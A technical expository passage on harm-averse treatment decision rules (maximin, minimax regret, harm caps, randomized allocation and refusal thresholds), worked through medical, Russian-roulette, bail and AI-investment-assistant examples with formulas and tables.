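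*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) proves a related result for people who are already on different treatments. If a limit on worst-case harm allows a group to change treatment, an optimal policy moves its members straight to the treatment with the best average outcome for people like them. The paper calls this leapfrogging, because nobody stops at a safer treatment in between.

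With graded outcomes, harm aversion can also change which alternative is best. Suppose everyone would have a utility of 5 without treatment. Drug A gives 80% of people a utility of 10 and the rest 0, and drug B gives everyone 7. Drug A has the higher average, 8 against 7, but its expected harm is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so drug B wins once λ exceeds 1. (There is no range here, because everyone has the same outcome under the default.)

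In the tuberculosis example, all three options have an average of 3.5, and switching away from the default might harm someone. A maximin doctor with any positive λ therefore stays with the default, whichever option that is. If the default is no treatment but she must prescribe something, she prefers the weak antibiotics, whose largest possible harm is 5/6, compared with 1 for the other treatment.

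These scores penalize expected harm. The supplement to *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* also considers a fixed penalty for each person left worse off by any amount. The doctor then treats when the average effect is at least the penalty times the largest possible share of people harmed. Calculating that share requires Makarov's bounds instead of the quantile formula.

### The guarantee on benefit and harm

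In an appendix, Richens and colleagues state that an agent stays within its chosen ratio of benefit to harm if it uses an upper bound on harm in place of the actual harm. They don't prove this, but the proof takes only a few lines.

Suppose the maximin decision-maker chooses action a when the default was available. The score of a must be at least the default's expected utility:

E[U(Y_a)] − λ·h_hi ≥ E[U(Y0)].

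Write τ for the difference in expected utility, as in the binary case. Then τ ≥ λ·h_hi. The true harm h is at most h_hi, so τ ≥ λh, whatever the true model is. Benefit exceeds harm by exactly τ, so b = τ + h, and therefore

b ≥ (1 + λ)h and h ≤ τ/λ.

If she keeps the default, benefit and harm are both zero, so the first inequality holds trivially. The second caps the harm using only a number from the trial. In the running example with λ = 1.5, it implies that treatment harms at most 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 of patients, which is also the largest harm the data allow.

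The proof works for any number of actions, for graded outcomes, and with any valid upper limit on harm, even a loose one. A doctor who can compute only a loose limit keeps the guarantee but treats less often. The default has to be one of the options, though. If the doctor must choose between two drugs and neither is the default, the drug with the better score may still do more harm than good.

With two actions, the maximin doctor treats in every case where trial data alone can establish the guarantee. Some compatible model has harm equal to h_hi, so if τ is less than λ·h_hi, benefit in that model is less than (1 + λ) times harm. With several actions the guarantee is less selective, because every alternative with τ ≥ λ·h_hi satisfies it. Among these, the one with the largest average effect need not have the highest score. The guarantee covers average benefit and harm across the patients concerned,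 and it does not count the benefit lost when the doctor withholds treatment.

Anyone who implements this from the appendix should correct a formula first. For a patient who has died on the treatment, Richens and colleagues bound the chance that she would have lived without it. Their Equation 81 prints the bound as the smaller of 1 and P(Y1 = 0)/P(Y0 = 1). The ratio is upside down. The share harmed, which is at most P(Y0 = 1), belongs on top, so the bound should be

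min(1, P(Y0 = 1)/P(Y1 = 0)).

For treatment 2, the printed version gives an upper bound of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which is too low because the true chance is 0.5. The corrected version gives 1. Multiplying 0.4 by the 20% who die gives an expected harm of 0.08, and a doctor using that figure would give treatment 2 up to λ = 3.75. At λ = 3.5, she would give it even though its benefit is only 4 times its harm, less than the 4.5 times she requires.

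### Worst-case loss against never treating or always treating

Ben-Michael and colleagues compare each proposed policy with a fixed one, such as never treating anyone. They calculate the most it could fall short of the fixed policy across all compatible models, then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Minimizing the largest shortfall from a fixed policy is the same as the maximin rule if the fixed policy is never treating and its expected utility is the same in every compatible model. The largest shortfall is then that constant minus the chosen policy's worst-case utility, so minimizing the largest shortfall maximizes the worst-case utility. Harm-penalized utility meets this condition, because an untreated population has expected utility m0, which the trial measures.

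The two differ when the doctor also judges inaction by what treatment would have done. Suppose λ = 2. One doctor uses harm-penalized utility. A second doctor assigns −1 to each untreated patient the drug would have saved, +3 to each untreated patient it would have killed, and 0 to everyone else, including all the patients she treats. In the running example, harm can be anything from 0 to 0.2, so the doctors' utilities have the following ranges.

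| | Not treating | Treating |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-penalized utility | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Utility that also judges inaction | −0.3 to 0.1 | 0 |

For both doctors the gain from treating is 0.3 − 2h, so they would always agree if they knew h. If they know only the range of h, each doctor following the maximin rule chooses the option whose value is certain. The first withholds treatment, because withholding is worth 0.5 and treating could be worth as little as 0.4. The second treats, because treating is worth 0 and withholding could be worth as little as −0.3.

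The supplement shows that for someone with the second doctor's utilities, the maximin rule is the same as minimizing the largest loss relative to always treating. For any positive λ, the doctor treats whenever τ is at least c/u_g. Harm aversion then has no effect, because the worst case for withholding a drug with a positive average effect is that the drug would have harmed nobody. For a negative λ, the same comparison leads to very aggressive treatment. If causing a death is half as bad as failing to prevent one, the doctor would give a drug that cuts survival from 0.5 to 0.25.

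Even a doctor who has chosen a value of λ and decided to plan for the worst still has to decide whether not treating is a neutral baseline. Harm-penalized utility treats it as neutral, which in medicine is often what people mean by "do no harm". But this adds a preference for inaction to the one that λ already expresses. In their numerical illustration, where λ is only 0.25, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the policy that minimizes loss relative to never treating withholds treatment from many people whom a doctor with full knowledge of the strata would treat. They consider this policy overly cautious and attribute that to the comparison with never treating. The minimax-regret rule, which compares each choice with the best one in each model, falls between the two extremes.

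### Capping harm instead of pricing it

Many people would find it easier to say how much harm they can accept than to say how much weight harm should get against benefit. They could choose the policy with the best average outcome among those whose worst-case harm stays below a limit. *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), takes this approach for a choice between two treatments, with a limit on the fraction of people harmed.

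A cap on harm needs an objective as well. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) requires the probability that a new person receives a treatment that harms them to be at most α. It points out that a doctor could meet this limit by treating a random fraction α of people regardless of what she knows about them, which would do little good.

Scauda and colleagues solve the problem by ranking groups of patients. The worst-case harm of a policy is the sum of the worst cases in each group, because the trial data do not link the coupling in one group to the coupling in another. For each group, they divide the average gain from switching to the best treatment by the largest harm the switch could do. The policy switches groups in descending order of this ratio until the worst-case harm reaches the cap. If the harm reaches the cap partway through a group, the policy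 switches only a random fraction of that group.

To see why this is optimal, suppose a policy switched some people with a ratio of 2 and left out others with a ratio of 3. Shifting a little of the permitted harm from the first group to the second would improve the average outcome without changing the total harm.

Scauda and colleagues give an example with three treatments, here called A, B and C, and two groups of patients. Patients are spread equally over the treatments, so there are six subgroups of equal size. Treatment B is best for group 1 and treatment C is best for group 2, so the other four subgroups could gain from switching.

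| Subgroup | Success rate now | After switching | Gain | Largest harm | Gain ÷ harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, on A | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.33 |
| Group 1, on C | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.25 |
| Group 2, on A | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Group 2, on B | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |

Group 1 ranks first by gain alone, but group 2 ranks first by gain per unit of possible harm. If the cap allows harm to one person in 60, a policy can switch both subgroups of group 2, which raises the success rate of the whole population by 11.7 percentage points. A policy that started with the largest gain would use up the same allowance by switching two thirds of the group 1 patients who are on A, which would raise the success rate by 5.6 points.

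The ratio τ/h_hi at which switching stops is a harm aversion λ. Groups with a higher ratio switch, which is the maximin rule with that λ. A group's ratio is the highest λ at which a maximin doctor would treat it, and it is 1.5 for both treatments in the running example. A tighter cap means a higher λ. If the cap is too loose to matter, λ = 0 and everyone who gains on average switches.

The supplement to Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper uses a different objective. There, the policy-maker minimizes the share of people who miss out on a useful treatment, subject to one cap on the share harmed and another on the number treated. Let μ be the price that the first cap puts on harm and ν the price that the second puts on each treatment. Treating a group is worthwhile when

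(τ + h) − μh − ν ≥ 0, or equivalently τ − (μ − 1)h ≥ ν.

Matching this to the rule written in terms of u_g and u_l gives μ = 1 + λ and ν = c/u_g. The weight on harm is λ when the objective is the average outcome, which already counts harm once, and 1 + λ when the objective counts only benefits. The minimax-regret rule has no such translation.

To use this form with trial data, we need the largest possible share of people who miss a useful treatment. In an untreated group, this share is τ + h_hi = min(m1, 1 − m0), which is 0.5 in the running example.

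Ben-Michael and colleagues use records of 5,735 intensive-care patients to calculate both shares for right heart catheterization, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors pass a tube into the pulmonary artery. If doctors use it on almost nobody, up to 25% of patients could be missing a procedure that would save them. If they use it on almost everyone, it could be killing up to 30%. The gap between these figures is about the size of the average effect, a 4.5-point rise in 30-day mortality. Varying u_l between half and twice u_g gives the policies in between, and a hospital could choose among them by looking at the two percentages instead of λ.

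Scauda and colleagues defend the cap with a much-debated example from Mueller and Pearl. A drug lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. It harms no women, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21%. Mueller and Pearl obtained these figures by combining a trial with non-experimental data. A doctor using harm-penalized utility has to decide the hard question of whether to withhold the drug from men, and would treat them only if λ is at most 0.28/0.21, or 1.33. A cap on harm requires only that women come first when not everyone can have the drug, which Scauda and colleagues consider uncontroversial.

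The cap then determines how many men receive the drug. With a fixed λ, the decision for one group doesn't depend on who else is in the population, but with a cap on total harm, a new group of patients with a better ratio can use up the allowance, so that another group loses its treatment. A cap also doesn't guarantee any ratio of benefit to harm. If the cap is loose enough, the policy treats a group whose average effect is barely above zero, even if the treatment might kill nearly as many people as it saves.

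## The minimax-regret rule and randomized choices

In the running example with λ = 2, treatment might lower harm-penalized utility by 0.1, but it might also raise it by 0.3. A maximin doctor withholds treatment because of the possible loss. A minimax-regret doctor also considers the 0.3 gain she might give up by withholding it.

### Regret against someone who knows the true harm

Regret is the amount by which a choice falls short of the best choice in the same causal model. The best choice is the one a doctor would make if she knew h, the share of patients the treatment harms, but not which patients they are. She would treat if τ ≥ λh. Under the minimax-regret rule, a doctor who doesn't know h picks the action whose largest regret across the compatible models is smallest. With τ = 0.3 and λ = 2, the largest regret from not treating is 0.3, which occurs if the drug harms nobody. The largest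 regret from treating is 0.1, which occurs if it harms 0.2 of patients, so she treats.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes regret as a measure of how much a decision suffers from not knowing the true state of the world. A state that is equally bad whatever anyone does adds nothing to regret, though it can determine a maximin choice. He also values regret because it treats adopting a worse treatment and rejecting a better one evenly, weighing each error by the welfare lost. A conventional hypothesis test favours the standard treatment and ignores the size of the loss.

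Others prefer minimax regret mainly because they distrust maximin. D'Adamo (2022), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, reports the criticism that worst-case rules are too conservative and too sensitive to small changes in the set of possibilities. He also quotes Berger, who called the principle "definitely suspect" in his 1985 textbook. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, trace the complaint of excessive pessimism to Savage in 1951 and consider it more serious for maximin than for minimax regret in realistic problems.

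The regret rule is less cautious than the maximin rule only because the informed decision-maker knows the share of patients of each type, but not which type each patient is. Suppose she knew every patient's type and treated only those whom the drug would save. Not treating would then have a regret of b = τ + h, and treating everyone would have a regret of (1 + λ)h. Both are largest when h = h_hi, so treating has the smaller maximum regret when τ ≥ λ·h_hi, which is the maximin rule. We therefore follow Ben-Michael and colleagues and let her know only the shares.

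### Half the harm aversion

Take one alternative, outcomes that are only good or bad, and a positive λ. If τ is negative, treatment is worse than the default in every compatible model, so the doctor keeps the default. If τ is positive, the smallest possible harm is zero, and the largest regrets are

not treating: τ, when h = 0

treating: max(0, λ·h_hi − τ), when h = h_hi.

Treating has the smaller of the two when λ·h_hi − τ ≤ τ, so the doctor treats when

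τ ≥ λ·h_hi/2.

This is the maximin rule with λ/2 in place of λ. The treatment must either multiply the survival rate or divide the death rate by at least 1 + λ/2. A cost of treatment c adds c/u_g to the right-hand side, as before. In the running example, the doctor gives either treatment on its own up to λ = 3, compared with λ = 1.5 under maximin. The rule is still strict when λ is large. If half of patients survive untreated and λ is 10, she requires a survival rate of 0.92 with treatment, while a maximin doctor requires 0.95.

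Corollary 3.3 of Ben-Michael and colleagues looks more complicated. When causing a bad outcome is worse than failing to prevent one, it distinguishes four cases, of which the main two say to treat if

m1 ≥ ((u_g + u_l)/(2u_g))·m0, when m0 + m1 < 1,

m1 ≥ (2u_g/(u_g + u_l))·m0 + (u_l − u_g)/(u_g + u_l), otherwise.

With u_l = (1 + λ)u_g, the upper line becomes m1 ≥ (1 + λ/2)·m0, and subtracting both sides of the lower line from 1 gives 1 − m1 ≤ (1 − m0)/(1 + λ/2). The other two cases, treating whenever the maximin rule does and withholding treatment whenever τ is negative, already follow from these inequalities. The four cases therefore reduce to τ ≥ λ·h_hi/2.

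The guarantee weakens accordingly. Treating now implies only that τ ≥ λh/2 in the true model, so

b ≥ (1 + λ/2)h and h ≤ 2τ/λ.

Under the minimax-regret rule, a doctor who wants benefit to be at least four times harm (λ = 3) can be sure only of a ratio of 2.5. Setting λ = 6 would restore the ratio of 4, but her decisions would then be the same as under the maximin rule with λ = 3. With one alternative and a single decision for everyone, the two rules differ only in what a given λ means, and nobody could tell from a doctor's decisions which rule she uses.

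Halving doesn't work for people who mind harm less than missed benefit. Minimax regret takes their tolerance for harm into account, while maximin ignores it. If causing a death is half as bad as failing to prevent one (λ = −0.5), then by the corollary, minimax regret accepts any drug that keeps at least two thirds of the original survival rate when survival is low. It would therefore accept a drop in survival from 0.3 to 0.2.

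With graded outcomes, the smallest possible harm can be above zero even when the treatment helps on average. The same comparison of regrets then gives

τ ≥ λ(h_lo + h_hi)/2,

so the doctor acts as if harm were at the midpoint of its range. This is at least as strict as τ ≥ λ·h_hi/2, and the ratio of 1 + λ/2 still holds. In the tuberculosis example, a harm-averse doctor still stays with the default under this rule.

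### Degrees of optimism

In 1951, Hurwicz proposed scoring each action by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, with weight α on the best. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, compares this rule with several other criteria when the data give only a range for the value of each action. The paper shows that minimax regret without a lottery coincides with the Hurwicz rule at α = 1/2, which scores each action by the midpoint of its range.

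The harm problem fits this framework because the default has a known value, m0, and the alternative's value is between m1 − λ·h_hi and m1 when τ is positive. Inserting these values into Cui's criteria gives the following rules for binary outcomes.

| Criterion | The doctor treats when |
|---|---|
| Maximax, which looks only at the best case | τ ≥ 0 |
| Hurwicz with optimism α | τ ≥ (1 − α)λ·h_hi |
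| Minimax regret, same decision for everyone | τ ≥ λ·h_hi/2 |
| Maximin | τ ≥ λ·h_hi |
| Standard care unless the alternative is certainly no worse | τ ≥ λ·h_hi |

The last two rows differ in general but agree here because the trial measures the default's value exactly, a case that D'Adamo also singles out.

Cui concludes that when the data leave a range, a decision rule can be best only by a chosen criterion, and suggests asking each person about their attitude to risk. For harm, such a questionnaire would have to separate harm aversion (λ) from optimism (α), because only the product (1 − α)λ affects the choice. A complete pessimist (α = 0) with λ = 2, for example, decides exactly like someone with λ = 4 and α = 1/2. Asking patients how they would trade *known* harms against known benefits would measure λ by itself.

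### Treating a random fraction

All these rules give the same decision to everyone who looks the same in the data. Suppose the doctor may instead treat a random fraction p of them. If the drug harms nobody, the informed decision-maker treats everyone, and the doctor falls short by (1 − p)τ. If the drug does its largest possible harm and λ·h_hi is above τ, the informed decision-maker treats nobody, and the doctor falls short by p(λ·h_hi − τ). Harm between these extremes causes smaller shortfalls. Raising p lowers one shortfall and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

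(1 − p)τ = p(λ·h_hi − τ), which gives p = τ/(λ·h_hi).

This applies when τ is between 0 and λ·h_hi. Below that range the doctor treats nobody, and above it she treats everyone. It is Cui's randomized rule applied to harm, and the largest remaining regret is

τ(λ·h_hi − τ)/(λ·h_hi).

Let M_a be the most by which action a could beat action b, and M_b the most by which b could beat a. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the largest regret under the minimax-regret rule as M_a·M_b/(M_a + M_b) with a lottery and as the smaller of M_a and M_b without one. In this problem, M_a and M_b are τ and λ·h_hi − τ. The lottery halves the largest regret when the two are equal and reduces it by a smaller fraction the further apart they are proportionally.

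At λ = 3 in the running example, the advantage of treating could be anything from −0.3 to 0.3, so treating everyone and treating nobody both have a largest regret of 0.3. Treating half the patients has a largest regret of 0.15. The table shows other values of λ.

| λ | Maximin doctor | Regret doctor, same decision for all | Largest regret | Fraction treated by lottery | Largest regret with lottery | Largest harm with lottery |
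|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | treats | treats | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | withholds | treats | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 3 | withholds | indifferent | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 6 | withholds | withholds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.05 |
| 10 | withholds | withholds | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.03 |

The last column is the fraction treated times the largest harm, which simplifies neatly:

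(τ/(λ·h_hi))·h_hi = τ/λ.

The maximin rule has the same ceiling on harm as the lottery, but the lottery's ceiling doesn't ensure the ratio of benefit to harm that the doctor wants. Treating fewer people leaves that ratio unchanged. At λ = 10, the doctor wants benefit to be eleven times harm, yet the lottery treats 15% of patients with a drug whose benefit may be only 2.5 times its harm. The lottery treats some patients whenever τ is positive, so it guarantees only that benefit exceeds harm.

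Maximin gains nothing from a lottery here, because the worst-case advantage of treating a fraction p of patients is p(τ − λ·h_hi), which is largest at p = 0 or p = 1. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes Manski's 2007 result that, in a problem with missing outcomes, minimax regret treats everyone alike only if one treatment is better whatever the missing data are. The harm problem has the same pattern. The lottery doctor treats everyone exactly when the maximin doctor does, and the two differ only in cases where she treats some patients and the maximin doctor treats none.

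### Is a lottery over patients acceptable?

Manski argues for splitting a population between treatments as a form of diversification. Giving everyone the new treatment risks one large error, and giving it to nobody risks another. Splitting risks both errors but makes each one smaller. A health agency deciding for thousands of people could reasonably diversify, as an investor does.

When a doctor has one patient, a lottery lowers regret only on average over draws, because the patient either gets the drug or doesn't. An agency that tossed a single coin for the whole country would have the same problem. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) shows how to build this objection into the criterion. When the data are uninformative and the possible gain and loss are equal, every rule that treats with an average probability of one half has the same worst-case average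 regret, including rules that let random noise in the data decide. If the criterion is instead the average of squared regret, which penalizes variation, the only optimal rule is to treat exactly half the population.

Many people also object to treating identical patients differently. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of "equal treatment of equals" often forbid fractional allocations. Obeying such a norm at most doubles the largest regret. Montiel Olea and colleagues add that a planner could technically avoid an explicit lottery by letting an irrelevant feature of the data decide, but they consider such rules unattractive and unnatural. Objections to an explicit lottery should apply to these rules too.

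Splitting patients often has the further advantage of working as an experiment. If the average effect is unknown, comparing the two groups reveals it, and later patients benefit. But randomizing more patients can't eliminate the range of possible harm, so the split would have to continue indefinitely. A lottery is therefore harder to defend when the uncertainty is about harm than when the drug is untested. It seems most defensible when the drug is scarce and some patients have to go without it anyway.

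### Several treatments

With more options, let L_a be action a's lowest possible harm-penalized utility (its maximin score), and let U_a be its highest, E[U(Y_a)] − λ·h_lo(a).

When all harms are relative to one fixed default action, any combination of values within these ranges is possible. The worst model for action a therefore puts a at its lowest value and its strongest rival at its highest, so the largest regret of a is

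max(0, max U_d − L_a),

where d runs over the other actions. The doctor picks the action with the smallest value. For two treatments this is Manski's rule, which selects A over B if U_B − L_A is less than U_A − L_B.

The halving result doesn't hold in the extension, because an action's regret depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the doctor in the running example can give treatment 1 or treatment 2, and λ is 2. Each treatment has a value between 0.4 and 0.8, and not treating is worth 0.5. The largest regret of either treatment is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, because the other one might be harmless, and the largest regret of not treating is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. She withholds both, although she would give either one if it were the only treatment available.

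A lottery over several actions gives each action a a probability p_a. If d turns out to be the best action, the worst model puts d at U_d and all the others at their lowest values, and the largest regret is

max over d of [U_d − p_d(U_d − L_d)] − Σ p_a·L_a.

Minimizing the largest regret over the probabilities is a linear program. In the example with λ = 2, the solution gives half the patients treatment 1 and the other half treatment 2, with a largest regret of 0.2. No one goes untreated, even though not treating is the best choice without randomization. Splitting patients between two possibly harmful treatments helps here because one may be harmless when the other isn't.

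### When the average effect itself is uncertain

Econometricians mostly study regret in problems where even the average effect is uncertain. In the main example from Montiel Olea and colleagues, a policy-maker has noisy estimates of a policy's effect in other countries and must decide whether to adopt it at home. She assumes that the effects in two countries differ by at most a fixed multiple of how different the countries are. Even perfect estimates from abroad would only narrow the effect at home to a range, which may include zero.

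Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that never adopting the policy, regardless of the data, is then an optimal maximin rule. A rule's expected welfare in each state of the world is the status-quo welfare plus the policy's effect times the probability that the rule adopts it. In states where the effect is zero or negative, adoption cannot raise welfare, so no rule's worst case is better than the lowest status-quo welfare among those states. Never adopting yields the status-quo welfare in every state, so no rule has a better worst case if status-quo welfare in the remaining states is at least as high as that minimum.

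In the proof, a rule is evaluated before the data arrive, over every state that might occur, including states where the policy is harmful but the estimates favor it. A doctor who knows m0 and m1 can discard every model with different survival rates. If τ is greater than λ·h_hi, every remaining model makes treatment better than the default, so the proof's premise fails and she treats. If some remaining model makes treatment no better, the proof applies and she keeps the default. The theorem thus reproduces the maximin threshold, and her decision depends on the data because they determine which models remain.

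The result would return if she had to fix her rule before the trial and judge it over all possible survival rates. No rule can score above zero in a population where nobody survives with or without the drug, and a rule of never treating cannot score below zero in any population. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, avoid this by holding fixed the quantities the data can identify and minimizing the largest risk or regret over the possibilities that remain. The harm rules do the same, with m0 and m1 as the identified quantities.

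Minimax regret does use the data in the policy-maker's problem, but it may not give a unique answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues find infinitely many optimal rules when the range is wide enough relative to the sampling error. The largest regret occurs where the true effects abroad are zero, so rules tie if they adopt half the time there and have no larger regret elsewhere. One of these rules always adopts for a fraction of the population that rises smoothly with the estimate. Another randomizes only when the estimate falls in a band around zero. The paper recommends the second rule because it randomizes least among a broad class of optimal rules, and policy-makers may be reluctant to randomize at all.

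These ties disappear when the identified quantities are known exactly. The doctor then solves a separate problem for each pair of survival rates, and each problem has a unique solution, the fraction τ/(λ·h_hi). Sampling error can also make the lottery unnecessary. This happens in the policy-maker's example if the largest possible difference between the effect at home and the effect in the most similar country is less than about 1.25 standard errors of that country's estimate. The unique optimal rule then adopts the policy for everyone or for no one, depending on the sign of a weighted average of the estimates.

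## How much benefit the cautious rules give up

A maximin doctor treats when τ ≥ λ·h_hi, so for every treatment that helps on average there is a level of harm aversion above which she refuses it:

λ* = τ/h_hi.

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, define λ*, called the refusal threshold here, as the largest harm aversion for which the available data justify treatment. It doesn't depend on anyone's λ, so a trial report could include it next to the average effect for readers to compare with their own harm aversion. Under minimax regret without a lottery, the corresponding threshold is twice λ* whenever the smallest possible harm is zero.

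Watson and Beckers calculate the threshold λ* for the trial in Mueller and Pearl's example, in which 21% of untreated patients and 49% of treated patients survive. The average effect is 0.28 and the largest possible harm is 0.21, so λ* is 1.33. For the men in that example, the largest possible harm equals the actual harm, so the maximin doctor decides as she would if she knew the actual harm. For the women, whom the drug never harms, a maximin doctor with λ = 2 refuses a treatment that would save 28 in every 100.

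A minimax-regret doctor with λ = 2 has a threshold of 2.67, so she treats both groups. This is right for the women but wrong for the men, because the drug's benefit to men is only 2.33 times its harm and she wanted a ratio of at least 3.

Watson and Beckers label the trial "undecided" at λ = 2 because the data are compatible with both answers. A maximin doctor withholds treatment in every undecided case, and the benefit lost depends on how far the actual harm is below its upper limit.

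### A copy of the default under another name

Suppose a company sells the standard drug in a new box. Half of patients survive with the old box, and a trial finds the same for the new one. If a patient's constitution determines her response to the drug, the new box changes nobody's outcome, so its harm is zero. But the trial shows only that m0 = m1 = 0.5, so the largest possible harm is min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. In the worst model, the new box kills everyone who would have survived with the old one and saves everyone who would have died. With λ = 1, the old box scores 0.5 and the new one scores 0.

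Patients lose nothing when a doctor refuses an exact copy, since they do equally well on the original. But suppose the new product is slightly better and raises survival from 0.50 to 0.51. The largest possible harm is then 0.49, and λ* is 0.01/0.49, or about 0.02. Almost any harm-averse doctor who follows the maximin rule will keep the old product, and one more patient in every hundred will die than would on the new one.

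Worst-case harm therefore jumps at the default. The default's harm is zero, but an alternative with nearly the same survival rate has a worst-case harm of nearly min(m0, 1 − m0), where m0 is the default's survival rate. The jump is larger when the default's outcome is more uncertain. It is 0.5 if half of patients survive under the default, but 0.01 if 99% do.

The doctor can approach the default without a jump in worst-case harm only by giving the alternative to a small random fraction p of patients. Harm is then at most p·h_hi, because everyone else receives the default itself. She can therefore reduce worst-case harm by departing from the default for fewer patients, but not by making the departure smaller.

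*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) uses a near-copy of this kind to criticize counterfactual utilities in general. A person forced to play Russian roulette chooses between a gun that kills with probability 1/6, which is the default, and one that kills with probability 1/7. Switching to the safer gun raises the chance of survival by 1/42. If the two spins are independent, the probability that the player would have survived the first gun but dies by the second is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Someone with λ above 0.2 therefore makes the absurd choice to keep the more dangerous gun. Without the independence assumption, the largest possible harm is 1/7 and the threshold is 0.17, so the absurdity comes mostly from the definition of harm and only a little from assuming the worst case.

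Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest keeping the asymmetric utility and changing the potential outcomes. They treat each person's outcome with a given gun as a random variable and apply the utility to that whole variable, before anyone spins the cylinder. Switching guns then raises everyone's chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7 and harms nobody.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* defends the original definition by applying the same numbers to bail decisions. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would avoid it under cash bail. A judge who still releases people no longer looks foolish. The example shows that the setting matters, but some of its appeal may come from the burden that bail puts on everyone who has to pay it. The cost c in the utility table already accounts for that burden without any harm aversion.

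Watson and Beckers study causal models in which outcomes stay random even after we fix all their causes. If a patient survives with probability C whether or not she receives a treatment, the treatment's harm is C(1 − C). When C is 0.5, the new box has a harm of 0.25 and the old one still has none, so the jump remains even if the doctor knows the whole model. Watson and Beckers conclude that a λ chosen with deterministic models in mind is stricter than intended, because almost every treatment has some harm in these models. They suggest using the harm of an ineffective treatment as a reference point when choosing λ.

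### Outcomes that vary on a scale

Many outcomes, such as blood pressure or a symptom score, follow something close to a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose the alternative raises the average by δ, and let σ0 and σ1 be the standard deviations under the default and the alternative. If the outcomes are jointly normal, the difference between them is also normal. Writing s for its standard deviation, expected harm is

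h = s·φ(δ/s) − δ·Φ(−δ/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. The coupling matters only through s:

- If ranks match, s is the difference between σ0 and σ1.
- If the outcomes are independent, s is the square root of σ0² + σ1².
- If ranks are reversed, s is σ0 + σ1.

Theorem 5 of Richens and colleagues gives the harm formula for matched ranks, because their model uses the same noise for both outcomes. Replacing the difference between the standard deviations with their sum gives the formula for the largest possible harm.

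Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and the average effect is half a standard deviation. With matched ranks, everyone gains 0.5 and the harm is zero. With independent outcomes, s is 1.41 and the harm is 0.35. With reversed ranks, s is 2 and the harm is 2 × 0.387 − 0.5 × 0.401 ≈ 0.573. A maximin doctor therefore refuses the treatment if λ is above 0.5/0.573, or about 0.87, while a doctor who knew that ranks match would give it at any λ.

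The table repeats the calculation for other effects. All effects and harms are in standard deviations.

| Average effect | Harm if independent | Largest possible harm | Refusal threshold if independent | Refusal threshold under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
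| 2 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 40 | 12 |

For small effects, the maximin threshold is roughly 1.25 times the effect. At λ = 10, a doctor would require an improvement of almost 1.9 standard deviations.

Worst-case harm falls as the effect grows, so with equal spread at every dose, the most effective dose also has the smallest worst-case harm. A maximin doctor then gives either that dose or nothing. In the fitted model of the antipsychotic, by contrast, harm aversion led to a slightly lower dose. A doctor who knows only the outcome distribution at each dose can't make that adjustment, and a tiny dose then has the largest worst-case harm, about 0.8 standard deviations.

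The share of people harmed is even harder to determine. With an average effect of half a standard deviation, Makarov's bounds allow anything from nobody to 80% of patients to be worse off. Sawant and Stensrud raise this problem for non-binary outcomes in general. They add that harm is largest when patients' outcomes with and without treatment are perfectly negatively associated, which is unlikely in practice because healthier patients tend to do better either way.

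In the tuberculosis example, the maximin decision depends on one unlikely possibility. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off and the rest worse off. If a doctor requires the share who benefit to be at least w times the share harmed, the data guarantee this only for w = 1, although it could be true for any w up to 2. The two shares are equal only if the antibiotics cure every patient who would have died untreated. If even one of those patients ended up with a resistant infection instead, more people would benefit than be harmed. The maximin doctor nevertheless refuses the antibiotics for any w above 1.

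### The certain ten dollars

In the investment example, Alice's return has a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can increase the stake up to 20-fold, add a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return $80. An assistant that penalizes variance never adds the $10, and penalizing harm was supposed to fix this.

It does solve the problem if the assistant knows that the market will do the same thing either way. Adding $10 then causes no harm, and multiplying the stake by 20 has an expected harm of $158, mostly from cases where Alice would have lost a little and now loses 20 times as much. The assistant multiplies the stake if λ is below about 11.9 and adds the $10 otherwise.

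Now suppose the assistant knows only the distribution of returns under each action. Adding $10 raises the mean from $100 to $110 and leaves the standard deviation at $100. This is the first row of the table above, so the assistant must allow for an expected harm of $75. In the worst model, the trade reverses Alice's luck, so she ends up with −$90 when she would have had $300 without it. The refusal threshold is 10/75, or about 0.13.

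For the multiplied stake, the average gain is $1,900 and the standard deviation of the difference is at most $100 + $2,000 = $2,100. The largest possible harm under the formula is $209, so the threshold is about 9.1. The assistant's tolerance for a reckless gamble is therefore almost 70 times its tolerance for a free gift.

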